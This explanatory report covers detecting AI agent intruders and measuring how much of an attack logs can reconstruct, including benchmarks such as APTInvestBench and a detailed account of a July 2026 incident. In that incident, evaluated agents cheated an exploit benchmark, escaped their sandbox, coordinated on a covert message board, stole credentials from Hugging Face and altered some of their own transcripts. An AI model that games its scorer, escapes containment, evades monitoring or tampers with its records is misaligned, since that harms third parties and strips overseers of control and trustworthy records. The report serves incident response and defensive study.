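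As a simple correction, the researchers propose accepting a declared name only if the classifier has writing samples for that model, and otherwise relying on the writing. This raised accuracy on the lying agents from 8% to 79% without lowering accuracy on the others. All three false names in the test belonged to models for which the classifier had no samples, so the correction remains untested on an agent that falsely claims to be a model the classifier has samples for. The agents were also told only to lie about their names, and were not told to change how they write.

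A small public deployment of the decoys has recorded real attacks. In one, the agent appeared to be DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which was in the tests. Declared names make such discoveries possible, because a classifier can only recognise models it has samples of. But nobody can score these identifications, because the true identity of a real attacker is unknown.

### Unapproved agents on office computers

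If an intruder installs its harness on the victim's machine, defenders can look for the agent program itself. Finding agents that employees run without approval is a related problem. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads, and repeated the tests five times.

The obvious way to detect an agent by its behaviour is to look for a program that holds a connection to a remote service and also runs commands. Software installers and administrators' automation scripts routinely do both. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that isn't AI. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin in the test as an agent. An inventory of installed products can miss agents, since a home-made one can be a script of a few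 dozen lines with no installer.

Canale and Soulis's own tool, Agent Detector, checks which service the program connects to, along with configuration files, installed software and Windows' records of past program runs. It uses a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 addresses of AI services. It flagged none of the twins and detected each agent in most of that agent's runs. Canale and Soulis don't rank the detectors, because the test was too small.

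Agent Detector's main weakness is timing. Many AI providers share internet addresses with unrelated services, so the tool identifies them from Windows' record of recent name lookups, which keeps a provider's name for only one to five minutes. A single scan detected an intermittently active agent about one time in three. If scans were independent, eight hourly scans would all miss such an agent about 4% of the time, or (2/3)⁸.

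That is acceptable for finding an employee's permanent assistant, but much less so for catching an intruder. The attackers in Sysdig's AWS case became administrators in about eight minutes. An agent that ran on a workstation for only that long would overlap with an hourly scan about one time in eight. Agent Detector also misses agents that run inside Windows' built-in Linux system or reach their model through an unlisted relay. Its rule for unknown agents looks for a shell, so it can miss an agent that edits files and sends web requests within its own process. If the harness runs on the attacker's machine, as in most of the tests described earlier, the victim's computer never connects to a model.

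## Measuring how much of an operation logs can reconstruct

Once a company has noticed an intruder, human or AI, it has to find out what the intruder did. A complete reconstruction lists the intruder's actions, their order, the affected systems and the links between them, such as which login led to which program. Each item needs records to support it, because the company will reset the accounts and rebuild the machines listed in the reconstruction and probably leave the others alone.

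In a test, evaluators can score each part against the action log:

- **Actions:** the share of the agent's actions that the investigator proves.
- **Order:** the share of pairs of actions that the investigator puts in the right sequence, with records for both.
- **Affected systems:** the share of affected machines that the report names, and the share of named machines that were affected. If the agent touched ten machines and the report names eight, six of them correctly, the shares are 60% and 75%.
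- **Links:** the share of real connections between actions that the report supports with records.

These scores all need a denominator. Investigators recovered 17,600 actions after the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, but calculating a recovery rate also requires knowing how many actions they missed.

### Joining records into a graph

Suppose an investigator starts with only the flow record of a large upload from a file server. The flow's addresses, ports and time match a Sysmon connection event, which names the process that made the upload. The process's start event gives its parent and its login session. The session number matches a login event, which gives the account and the address the login came from. The company's address assignments show which laptop had that address on the afternoon of the upload.

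Each of these joins can go wrong:

| Join by | What it connects | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Process | A program with its files, connections and child programs | Windows reuses process numbers |
| Account or session | A login with the programs run under it | The account's owner may be working at the same time |
| Address | Records on different machines | Addresses change hands, and several machines can share one |
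| Time | Records with no identifier in common | Unrelated events coincide, and clocks disagree |

Time is the weakest basis for a join, and investigators mostly use it to narrow down the other three.

A provenance graph stores the results of many joins. It shows which process acted on what, and each arrow is labeled with an action and a time. *HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds of item: processes, files, network connections and registry keys. Each item has an identifier that is hard to confuse with another's. For example, a process is identified by its number, start time and host, and a file by its number on the disk, which stays the same if someone renames the file.

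The graph helps most when related events are far apart in time. If an agent writes a script on Monday and a scheduled task runs it on Thursday, a search of the minutes around either event will miss the other, but arrows connect both events to the same file. An investigator can follow the arrows backwards from an alert to the point of entry, then forwards to everything the intruder affected. The method works badly for busy programs. A backup program, for example, reads every file on the disk, so following its arrows leads to all of them. Losing a single record can also split the graph into parts with no path between them.

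### Sufficient record sets

APTInvestBench, which Wang and colleagues released in September 2026, scores a reconstruction by actions rather than by the number of records an investigator finds. APT stands for advanced persistent threat, a capable intruder that stays in a network for a long time. The number of records is a poor measure because ten records of the same process start prove only one action, while two different records that are useless individually may be conclusive when combined.

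For each action, the benchmark defines sufficient record sets. Each set is a combination of records that together prove the action. An action is recoverable if the available logs contain at least one complete set. With all logs available, 70.1% of the recoverable actions need at least two records, and 63.4% have more than one sufficient set.

In one attack, a web server's process created a file called error2.aspx. The file record lists the process only by an identifier, which a separate process record links to the program. Together, the two records prove that the web server wrote the file, but proving that the file was a backdoor would take further evidence.

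Another action is a program's regular contact with an outside server. Identifying it requires at least three web requests over at least 60 seconds, with the longest gap no more than twice the shortest. Three of the records pass because they span about 411 seconds and their gaps, 239.7 and 171.1 seconds, have a ratio of 1.40. Any two of them would fail because two requests can't show a pattern.

The full benchmark contains 523 actions and 10,507 attack records, or about 20 records per action. Many of those records are redundant, so an agent could leave far fewer without making its actions any harder to prove. Losing one crucial record could also make an action unprovable while barely changing the event count.

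### How APTInvestBench works

The researchers screened 6,217 reports about real intrusions and used some of them to build 56 attack reconstructions. They described each attack in a structured file, filled in missing details such as host names and times, and used software to generate the records that endpoint, network and application sensors would have written. The 16.4 million records include background activity and are in 16 log formats. The attacks last from about one hour to 24 hours.

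The researchers then hid some of the records to imitate different logging practices. Some of the seven conditions don't apply to every attack, so the total is 370 investigation cases. The recoverability figures below cover 75 actions from the ten attacks in the main tests.

| Condition | Records the investigator can search | Recoverable actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All of them | 97.3% |
| Endpoint-only | Those from hosts, including connections that host sensors logged | 85.3% |
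| Network-only | Those from network sensors | 37.3% |
| Tiered retention | The last 8 hours from hosts, 6 from networks and applications, and 4 from the network's edge | 65.3% |
| Sampling | All host records and about half of the groups of network events | 94.7% |
| Targeted suppression | All except those that prove one chosen action | 85.3% |
| Matched benign removal | All except an equal number of harmless records | 97.3% |

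Host records are more useful than network records for reconstructing the actions. Of the 75 actions, 64 are recoverable from host records alone and 28 from network records alone. These counts include 19 actions recoverable from either source, so the two sources cover 64 + 28 − 19 = 73 actions. Full logs also recover 73, so none of these actions required combining the two sources. Adding network logs to host logs makes nine more actions recoverable, while adding host logs to network logs makes 45 more recoverable.

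Short retention, which kept only the last few hours of logs, made 24 actions unrecoverable, while sampling, which discarded half of the network event groups, made only two unrecoverable. The last two conditions show that the number of missing records is a poor guide to how many actions become unrecoverable. The researchers removed the same number of records in both, but only targeted suppression reduced the number of recoverable actions.

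### Where actions get lost

Each investigator in the benchmark is a language model working through a harness. It receives three leads, one from the attack and two from background activity, without being told which is which. It can search the logs but can't see the answers. It then submits a report that cites specific records for each activity it claims and puts guesses in a separate section that earns no credit.

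The score uses four counts:

- *N*, all the actions in the answer key
- *R*, the actions recoverable from the available logs
- *O*, the recoverable actions for which the investigator's searches returned a sufficient record set
- *K*, the actions for which the report cites a sufficient record set

Overall recovery is then the product of three rates:

*K*/*N* = (*R*/*N*) × (*O*/*R*) × (*K*/*O*).

The three rates measure the logs, the search and the report. Suppose an agent carries out 20 actions. The logs can prove 16, the investigator's searches return enough evidence for eight, and the report cites enough for five:

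5/20 = (16/20) × (8/16) × (5/8) = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.625 = 25%.

Comparing the factors shows that, in this example, improving the investigator's searches would help most and adding sensors would help least. With perfect logs and the same investigator, the report would prove 0.5 × 0.625 ≈ 31% of the actions. With the existing logs, it would prove 40% if it cited everything the searches had returned, and 50% if the investigator found evidence for all 16 recoverable actions but still left out three-eighths of them when writing up.

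### What the models recovered

Across the seven conditions, the eleven models' searches returned sufficient evidence for an average of 44.3% of recoverable actions, and their reports supported 25.0%. The second figure, *K*/*R*, excludes actions that the logs couldn't prove. In the cases used to compare the models, 81.8% of actions were recoverable, so *K*/*N* was about 20%.

The averages combine weak and strong models:

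| Model | Evidence acquired (*O*/*R*) | Kept in the report (*K*/*O*) | Supported by citations (*K*/*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 63.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 60.0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 71.4% | 41.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 45.7% | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 18.3% | 23.5% | 4.3% |

GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eleven models, acquired four times as much evidence as MiniMax-M2, but it still left out more than a third of the actions it had enough evidence to prove. These omissions seem easier to fix than failed searches, since the records were already in the search results.

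Complete reconstructions were rare. Among 43 cases with at least three recoverable actions, GPT-6 Astra supported at least one action in 95.3% and at least half the actions in 44.2%, but never all of them. Only GPT-5.6 Sol produced complete reconstructions, in two cases.

The models did worse at stating the order of events. Of 208 pairs of actions whose order the logs could prove, GPT-6 Astra explicitly linked and supported only 24. But the times in its reports gave the order for 40 of the 41 pairs in which it had supported both actions. An incident team could therefore get a better timeline by sorting the actions by time than by relying on the report's links.

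Citation coverage doesn't fall if a report cites irrelevant records, so an investigator that cited every record its searches returned would have a perfect *K*/*O*. The results for the harnesses tested with MiniMax-M3 show signs of this effect. Ref-ReAct kept 88.6% of its acquired actions, compared with 69.0% for Codex, but cited about twice as many records per supported action. The score also doesn't measure whether the report describes the cited records correctly. Wang and colleagues have separate measures for irrelevant citations, and anyone using the benchmark should publish them alongside coverage.

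### Similar totals with different actions

A small change in coverage can hide a large change in what the report proves. The researchers compared full logs with endpoint-only logs, using only actions recoverable under both. Each of the eleven models faced the same 41 actions, for a total of 451 results. Coverage fell from 27.5% to 25.9%, or by 1.6 points:

supported with full logs: 124

lost with endpoint-only logs: 44

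newly supported: 37

supported with endpoint-only logs: 124 − 44 + 37 = 117

Of the 124 previously supported actions, 44 (35.5%) lost their support even though the remaining logs could still prove them. This matters to a company because evidence that the intruder entered one server doesn't make up for missing evidence about another.

In 32 of the 44 losses, the model's searches never returned a sufficient record set. In the other 12, they returned one, but the report didn't cite it. One of the failed searches was in the web server attack. With full logs, the investigator found the two records that proved who had created error2.aspx. Both records were still in the endpoint-only logs, but there the investigator searched for web access logs that no longer existed and never found the two records.

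The 35.5% probably overstates the effect of the missing logs. Each condition had its own run, and a language model can search differently even when given identical logs. To separate the two causes, evaluators should repeat the investigation several times under each condition and measure how many actions change between repeats.

### Generated attacks and AI investigators

The recoverability figures are probably too high for real networks. The software that generated the records gave them consistent identifiers across sensors, which makes joins easier than in a company with dropped records and inaccurate clocks. The source reports on real intrusions are also biased toward what investigators managed to reconstruct, so *N* probably omits actions that left no usable trace.

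The attacks also came from reports on known groups and malware, not AI agents, whose actions may be easier or harder to prove.

All of the tested investigators were language models, so the results don't show how well human responders would do. The first factor, *R*/*N*, depends only on the logs and the rules for sufficient evidence, so it should apply to people too, although they can often get evidence from outside the logs by copying a disk or asking an employee about a login. The other two factors could be quite different for people. The models' median investigation times ranged from 3 to 15 minutes, whereas a human team may spend weeks on one intrusion. People also know which servers matter and which odd-looking scripts are routine, but they get tired and can't read thousands of records in an afternoon. A fair comparison would give both the same logs, leads and reporting rules, and record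 how long each took.

### Damaged records and other benchmarks

Intruders sometimes destroy records, and a language model reconstructing the attack may then invent the missing links. Zhao and colleagues' HunterAgent lets a model suggest links but checks them against the surviving records. It averaged an F1 of 86.1% across three public datasets and the researchers' own set of 40 attack traces. Invented links appeared in 6.4% of its reconstructed paths, compared with 61.5% for unconstrained agents.

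The researchers also tested the system after deleting 70% of the records in a targeted way. It found less of each attack, but more than 84% of what it reported was correct. In 95.7% of investigations it stopped and reported insufficient evidence instead of inventing a chain. That is the right behaviour for an investigator, but it means the system usually did not finish the reconstruction, so its high precision does not imply a high recovery rate. The results also assume that at least one independent source of records survives. The system's exact lead over the best rival agent is uncertain, since Zhao and colleagues give it as 26.7 points in their abstract and 28.4 in their introduction.

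Several other benchmarks test AI investigators on smaller sets of attacks. Wang and colleagues compare theirs with four of them:

- ExCyTIn-Bench asks questions about eight re-enacted attacks.
- DiagChain asks for the sequence of steps in 23 attacks taken from public logs.
- SynthChain covers seven re-enacted attacks on software suppliers.
- RAG-SIA combines public data with a re-enactment.

One advantage of re-enactments over APTInvestBench is that real sensors wrote the records. AuditBench, the attack-investigation benchmark with raw and condensed lab logs, shares this advantage. Its condensed logs keep the kind of link that proved who wrote error2.aspx. But if condensing merges repeated connections into one line, it can destroy the evidence of regular contact, which requires three separate connection times. Evaluators should therefore check what the logs can reconstruct both before and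 after condensing.

Network alerts cover less than the full network records in APTInvestBench, and they reveal reconnaissance much better than persistence. A scan consists of network traffic, but an agent that makes its program restart at every login changes the host, possibly without sending anything over the network. The intrusions in Yang and colleagues' study partly fit this pattern, since those that set off relevant network alerts mostly involved scanning or flooding. Investigators with only network alerts could therefore reconstruct an intruder's reconnaissance in detail but find almost no evidence of persistence.

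### Which logs to keep, and for how long

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary advice for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would say AI. It covers what it calls SI control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits. This definition includes an agent that escapes from a test, but not one that a criminal directs at a victim. NSA (2026) gives unauthorised network activity, data theft and the compromise of other systems as examples.

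The document has ten practices, grouped under preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The fifth is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. Several others affect how much evidence there will be:

- Organisations should route any network access the agent needs through a monitored gateway. The gateway's records are then outside the agent's own machine.
- They should use single-use infrastructure where possible. This limits what an agent can leave behind, but deleting a machine also deletes its logs, so the logs need to be copied elsewhere first.
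- They should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Logs that the agent can edit are therefore weak evidence.
- They should validate and secure their monitors, and set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents. An outsider may hold the only records of what the agent did on its systems.

This advice and the benchmark results suggest that a company that can't keep everything should start with process starts and file changes from its hosts, including the identifiers that connect them. Login events with their session numbers come next, followed by flows, DNS queries and cloud activity logs. An organisation that runs agents should also keep the action log, the prompts and outputs, the agent's permissions and the exact model version. Amazon Web Services (2026) reports that its customers often lack prompt logs, model version histories and records of agents'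 decisions, none of which they can create after an incident.

The retention period has to cover the intrusion, the delay before anyone notices it, and the time needed to collect the logs:

retention ≥ length of intrusion + delay before discovery + time to collect.

The intrusion Elastic followed lasted 16 days. If a similar one were discovered 60 days after it ended, and collecting the logs took two more weeks, the logs would have to be kept for at least 16 + 60 + 14 = 90 days. Keeping them for only 90 days would leave no margin for a slower discovery. The US federal baseline of six months searchable and a year retrievable would cover this case comfortably.

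Records that are needed together to prove an action should be kept for the same length of time. If a company keeps process records for a year but file records for only 30 days, after 30 days it can no longer prove which program wrote a file. Keeping one log for a long time can therefore lead a company to overestimate how far back it can reconstruct events.

More detailed guidance on evidence may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the findings of a May meeting with more than 400 participants. Its areas for future work include monitoring, evidence collection and an update of NIST's general guide to incident response.

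In its August logging guidance, CISA asks agencies to plan around whether they can use their logs when an attack hits, according to Help Net Security. An organisation can find out by measuring its own *R*/*N*. A tester carries out 20 actions on its network, such as logging in and copying a file, and keeps a private list of them. Three months later, someone who knows the list checks how many of the actions they can still prove from the surviving logs. A second person, who has only the logs and one lead, then tries to reconstruct the operation, which gives the other two factors.

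## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: alarms and reconstruction

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is unusually well documented because both Hugging Face and OpenAI, which was running the agents, published their findings. It started while OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated environments) without direct internet access, but could install software packages from a shared internal store. OpenAI notes in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

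On 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in the package store to reach the internet. They took over a code-testing sandbox that an unrelated party had left open on a cloud service, and ran much of the attack from there. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's production systems through flaws in how the company processes uploaded datasets, and kept access until the company cut them off on 13 July. An unreleased research model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

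### What the 17,613 actions count

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives about 17,600 recovered attacker actions in about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face's interactive replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. The daily counts below come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT services firm noze.

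| Day | Recovered actions | Share | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% | Escaping OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a way to send commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% | Entering Hugging Face and spreading through its clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% | Copying data out, keeping access, cleaning up |

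The recovered actions span about 108 hours, an average of 163 an hour, and the rate on 11 July was 320 an hour. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents spent only about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face, so a rate for the company's own network must be calculated over the shorter period. Hugging Face originally conflated the two periods, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records its correction.

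Most of the actions failed. Hugging Face said they "went nowhere" (Fortune, 2026). Only 56 of them, or 0.3%, copied data out, according to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, an analysis from a security-testing company.

An action in this count is a step that investigators recovered from the agents' own logs, such as a shell command or a program submitted to the hijacked sandbox, not a record in Hugging Face's telemetry. The company's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), confused the two by describing the attackers' action log as "more than 17,000 recorded events". The number of actions can differ greatly from the number of telemetry records. The agents planted a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. On a single machine, that makes 86,400 ÷ 5 = 17,280 requests a day, nearly as many as all the recovered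 actions, yet planting the script might count as one action. An agent's reading of a stored object that contained 136 keys is also one action.

The published figure of 17,613 actions covers mainly what passed through one hijacked sandbox, and the real total must be several times larger. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. The published figure would mean only 25 actions per agent, though many of the agents ran for days. Agents also sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, each of which took at least one action.

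### Four alarms

| Date | Trace that raised the alarm | What it led to |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A port sweep inside OpenAI's research network | Responders linked it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An outage of the package store | Responders found a break-in and rebuilt the store |
| 11–13 July | Weak signals that Hugging Face's software correlated | Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July |
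| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls tied to the package store's cloud roles | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and, a day later, found its link to Hugging Face |

Scans such as port sweeps are among the easiest intruder activities to notice. On 26 June, the day before the sweep alert, agents had taken the more serious step of gaining administrator access to the package store and creating two administrator accounts. OpenAI first mentions responders finding an unauthorised account on 5 July, nine days later. New administrator accounts are normally rare, so an alert weighted by rarity might have caught these sooner.

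Agents inadvertently set off the alarm on 5 July by using the package store so heavily that it stopped working. Responders fixing it found the unauthorised account and programs that let agents run commands on the store. OpenAI removed the shared password that agents had been using, blocked the flawed route and brought up a rebuilt store early on 6 July. Evaluations resumed the next day. Agents reached the internet again through a different flaw at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

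On both occasions the responders had seen only a small part of the agents' activity. Agents had been leaving messages for one another in the package store since 12 May, and an internal team noticed this around 26 May. The responders to the 27 June alert recognised the store as an improvised message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not see its significance. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents used a new board on the rebuilt store to share stolen credentials and assign work to one another.

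The board left a large trace. The relevant part of the store held about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. On an initial inspection, Wijk and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of those that weren't messages looked like ordinary use. Comparing the number of new entries per day with a normal baseline would probably have revealed the abuse within days. That would have given somebody a reason to investigate, though it wouldn't have explained what the agents were saying.

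The intrusion into Hugging Face took place mostly over the weekend of Saturday 11 July. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, describes the early reconnaissance as low-confidence probes that each fell below the threshold for escalation. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security signals, and says that correlating several of them exposed the compromise. On Thursday 16 July it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so apparently nobody acted on the signals before Monday.

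That was too late to contain much of the intrusion. Agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 UTC on Saturday, and OpenAI estimates that they had administrator access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) less than 13 hours later.

The alarm on 19 July was triggered by agents in later test runs attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not directly by the Hugging Face intrusion. A monitoring tool flagged the agents' calls at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

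While investigating this, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had kept in an outside storage account. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. These few exact identifiers linked the two cases, which a count of events could not have done.

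### Records, alerts and escalation

A defender can miss an intruder because no sensor recorded the activity, no rule flagged the record, or nobody acted on the alert. Each failure needs a different fix, and all three occurred to some degree in this incident.

Recording seems to have been the smallest problem, since both companies later found ample evidence in their logs. But OpenAI is now adding sensors to hosts and a common standard for monitoring identity and network activity across its research systems, which suggests that coverage had been uneven. It had also monitored models' written reasoning less in research runs like these than in the coding agents its staff used. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded the monitor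 after learning what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

OpenAI's alerting failed during the attack. The company describes no alert between 5 and 19 July, when its agents reached the internet, broke into another company and then attacked OpenAI's own systems.

On 27 June, by contrast, the alert worked and people investigated it, but they decided against stopping the run.

Accounts differ on what went wrong at Hugging Face. noze writes that several security tools produced signals but nothing combined them in time. Hatagale writes that the software did combine them, and failed only to raise the alert's severity and page the on-call team. Hugging Face's first statement fits Hatagale's version better. In it, the company credits the detection to correlating signals, and lists among its repairs that a severe signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. If Hatagale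 is right, paging the on-call team on Saturday might have helped much more than better sensors.

OpenAI also plans to change how alerts are escalated. The most severe alerts will page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The policy will be hard to maintain if false alarms are common, because every alert that staff can't rule out in time will interrupt research.

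The volume of the agents' activity caused the outage that exposed the break-in at OpenAI, but it also gave investigators at Hugging Face more to search. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's view that the noise of thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path. Behavior that a transcript judge might reasonably have called reckless therefore made the agents harder to follow.

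### Rebuilding the attack from the agents' own logs

While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from the hijacked sandbox. The reconstruction then involved four kinds of work:

1. Analysts extracted the agents' shell commands and submissions from these logs.
2. They matched the commands to Hugging Face's own records, mainly from the machines that process datasets and from its programming interface.
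3. They decoded the payloads, the pieces of code and data that the agents had sent in compressed and encrypted form.
4. They grouped the actions into clusters, built the timeline, listed the exposed credentials and separated real damage from decoy activity.

Analyzing the intrusion by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face used AI agents. It first tried commercial models, but their safety rules blocked requests full of real attack commands. noze identifies these models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). Running it on the company's own machines also kept the stolen credentials from going to an outside provider. Hugging Face estimates that the AI analysis took hours, while the usual methods would have taken days.

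The company doesn't report how often GLM-5.2 misread or misplaced an action. The agents' logs were close to the action log of a test, so the model mostly had to interpret known commands rather than discover them. That is easier than the investigations in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, but a model can still mistake an attempted action for a successful one.

According to Lee, the logs were full of agents' monologues and pieces of benchmark code that looked like real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine). Hugging Face couldn't tell the benchmark code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a report by security chiefs that lists invented log artifacts and repeated actions among the signs of an AI intruder.

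Elastic also reports that the responders saw agents repeat actions that had already succeeded, follow skilled moves with malformed commands, and leave encryption keys behind. The repeated actions inflate a raw event count.

### What Hugging Face's logs alone would have shown

Few victims obtain their attacker's logs. The total of 17,613 actions combines the agents' logs with Hugging Face's, so it doesn't show how many actions the company could have proved from its own logs alone.

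The dates give a rough estimate of what would have been missing. Hugging Face recovered 4,914 actions (3,779 + 1,135), or 28% of the total, from the two days before agents entered the production systems on 11 July. Some of these were requests to its public website, which its platform logs may have recorded. Most of the escape from OpenAI and the takeover of the outside sandbox happened on other organisations' machines, where Hugging Face had no sensors.

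Elastic has matched the stages of the attack inside Hugging Face's network to records that could reveal them. It worked from public reports and mock data, so its list covers what a victim could have logged rather than what Hugging Face held. The table uses Elastic's categories and adds the likely gaps.

| Stage | Record that could show it | What the record would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files through a malicious dataset | The upload and later requests, in platform logs | A process start, because no new program ran |
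| Running commands on a processing machine | Process events from the host or container | The agent behind them, since they ran as the normal service |
| Using stolen cluster credentials | Audit logs of Kubernetes, the software that manages the clusters | Proof that the usual service wasn't the user |
| Using stolen cloud credentials | CloudTrail records | The same |
| Sending results out | Network flows, and uploads to Hugging Face's own public site | Readable content, because of the encryption |

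With good logging, Hugging Face could probably have established what happened on its own systems, including which machines the agents controlled and which credentials they used. The opening file theft gave the agents their first production credentials, but it would have been easy to miss, and a footprint measure based on process starts would have scored it at zero.

The agents had also left files in public dataset repositories, where outsiders could study them. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the AI security company HiddenLayer, draws on more than 500 of these files. The files are a useful independent source, but they contain only what the agents stored there.

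The logs were much weaker evidence of who was responsible. On 16 July, after analysing the agents' logs, Hugging Face still didn't know which model had attacked it. It thought the attacker might be using an unrestricted open-weight model or a jailbroken commercial one. OpenAI provided the answer four days later.

### The secrets that a plain search missed

Some of the stolen material in Hugging Face's logs was encoded. noze reports that a plain text search found only 25% of the exposed secrets, and that decoding the payloads recovered four times as many. Hatagale gives the same ratio and adds that most of the secrets found were access tokens.

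The figures are consistent if "four times as many" refers to the new total. For example, if a plain search finds 25 secrets and decoding brings the total to 100, the plain search found 25% of them. If decoding had instead added four times as many secrets to the original 25, the total would be 125 and the plain search would have found only 20%.

The two reports don't confirm each other, because both rely on Hugging Face's timeline. Neither gives the number of secrets behind the ratio. It is unclear whether the company counted a token once or every time it appeared. Some tokens also expire so quickly that finding them has no practical effect. The 25% is a share of the secrets investigators eventually found, and they decoded most but not all of the payloads, so a plain search may have found an even smaller share of everything exposed.

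Even with these doubts, the finding matters for cleaning up after an intrusion, because a company that replaced only the credentials its text search had found would have left about three quarters of the known ones in place. Hugging Face also began replacing its secrets more broadly as a precaution, so it did not rely on the list.

The decoding also depended on luck, because according to Hatagale the agents had leaked their encryption key across their own logs. Without the logs from the hijacked sandbox, Hugging Face might have been unable to read the same encrypted data. How much an investigator can prove therefore depends on whether the surviving records can be read, as well as on which ones survive.

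### The investigation from the operator's side

OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, sent three researchers to study the transcripts at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They also had 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments of larger files, and after reassembly the entries came to just over 70,000 messages and files.

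Nobody could read all the transcripts, so the researchers handed most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided. That is roughly $300 per transcript, far more than most companies could spend on reviewing a test.

The AI analysts were unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which could make its behaviour sound more innocent. They also produced well over a thousand pages, too many for the researchers to check thoroughly. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The researchers found no case of it lying to them, but they couldn't rule out that it had.

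The way OpenAI selected the transcripts also affected the result. It first gave the researchers about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of known intrusion steps. Such a search tends to miss activity that nobody has yet recognised. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents whose records mentioned the message board, including some from the first set. The researchers then expanded and revised their findings considerably.

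To test whether this set was complete, the researchers randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it because many were missing small parts. Other evaluators could repeat this check with little effort, but a sample of 100 gives only a rough figure. Even if the researchers had traced every sampled message, up to 3% of all messages could still have come from agents outside the set.

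The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only in small tests, so even an operator's log needs checking against an independent source.

The two companies' accounts differ on the timing and extent of the intrusion. Hugging Face dates the first administrator-level command in the hijacked sandbox to 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI dates its first confirmed one to 11:34, more than seven hours later, though it may have lacked the earliest records. OpenAI also confirms that agents took full control of at least one Hugging Face production machine, whereas noze's summary of the victim's timeline gives eleven. These figures are compatible, but a victim that relied on the operator of the attacking agents for its list of machines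 to rebuild could have missed ten.

The operator's records were more informative about motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many agents already believed that their tasks were impossible. An agent with either aim would search the same datasets, so it would have been hard to identify the main aim from the commands alone.

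### What remained unknown

- **The total number of actions.** Hugging Face retrieved only some of the agents' logs, so nobody can calculate a recovery rate.
- **Why so many agents stopped at once.** Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped running, including the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process but couldn't identify it. Hugging Face hadn't yet cut the agents off, so the fall in actions that day is poor evidence that its defences were working.
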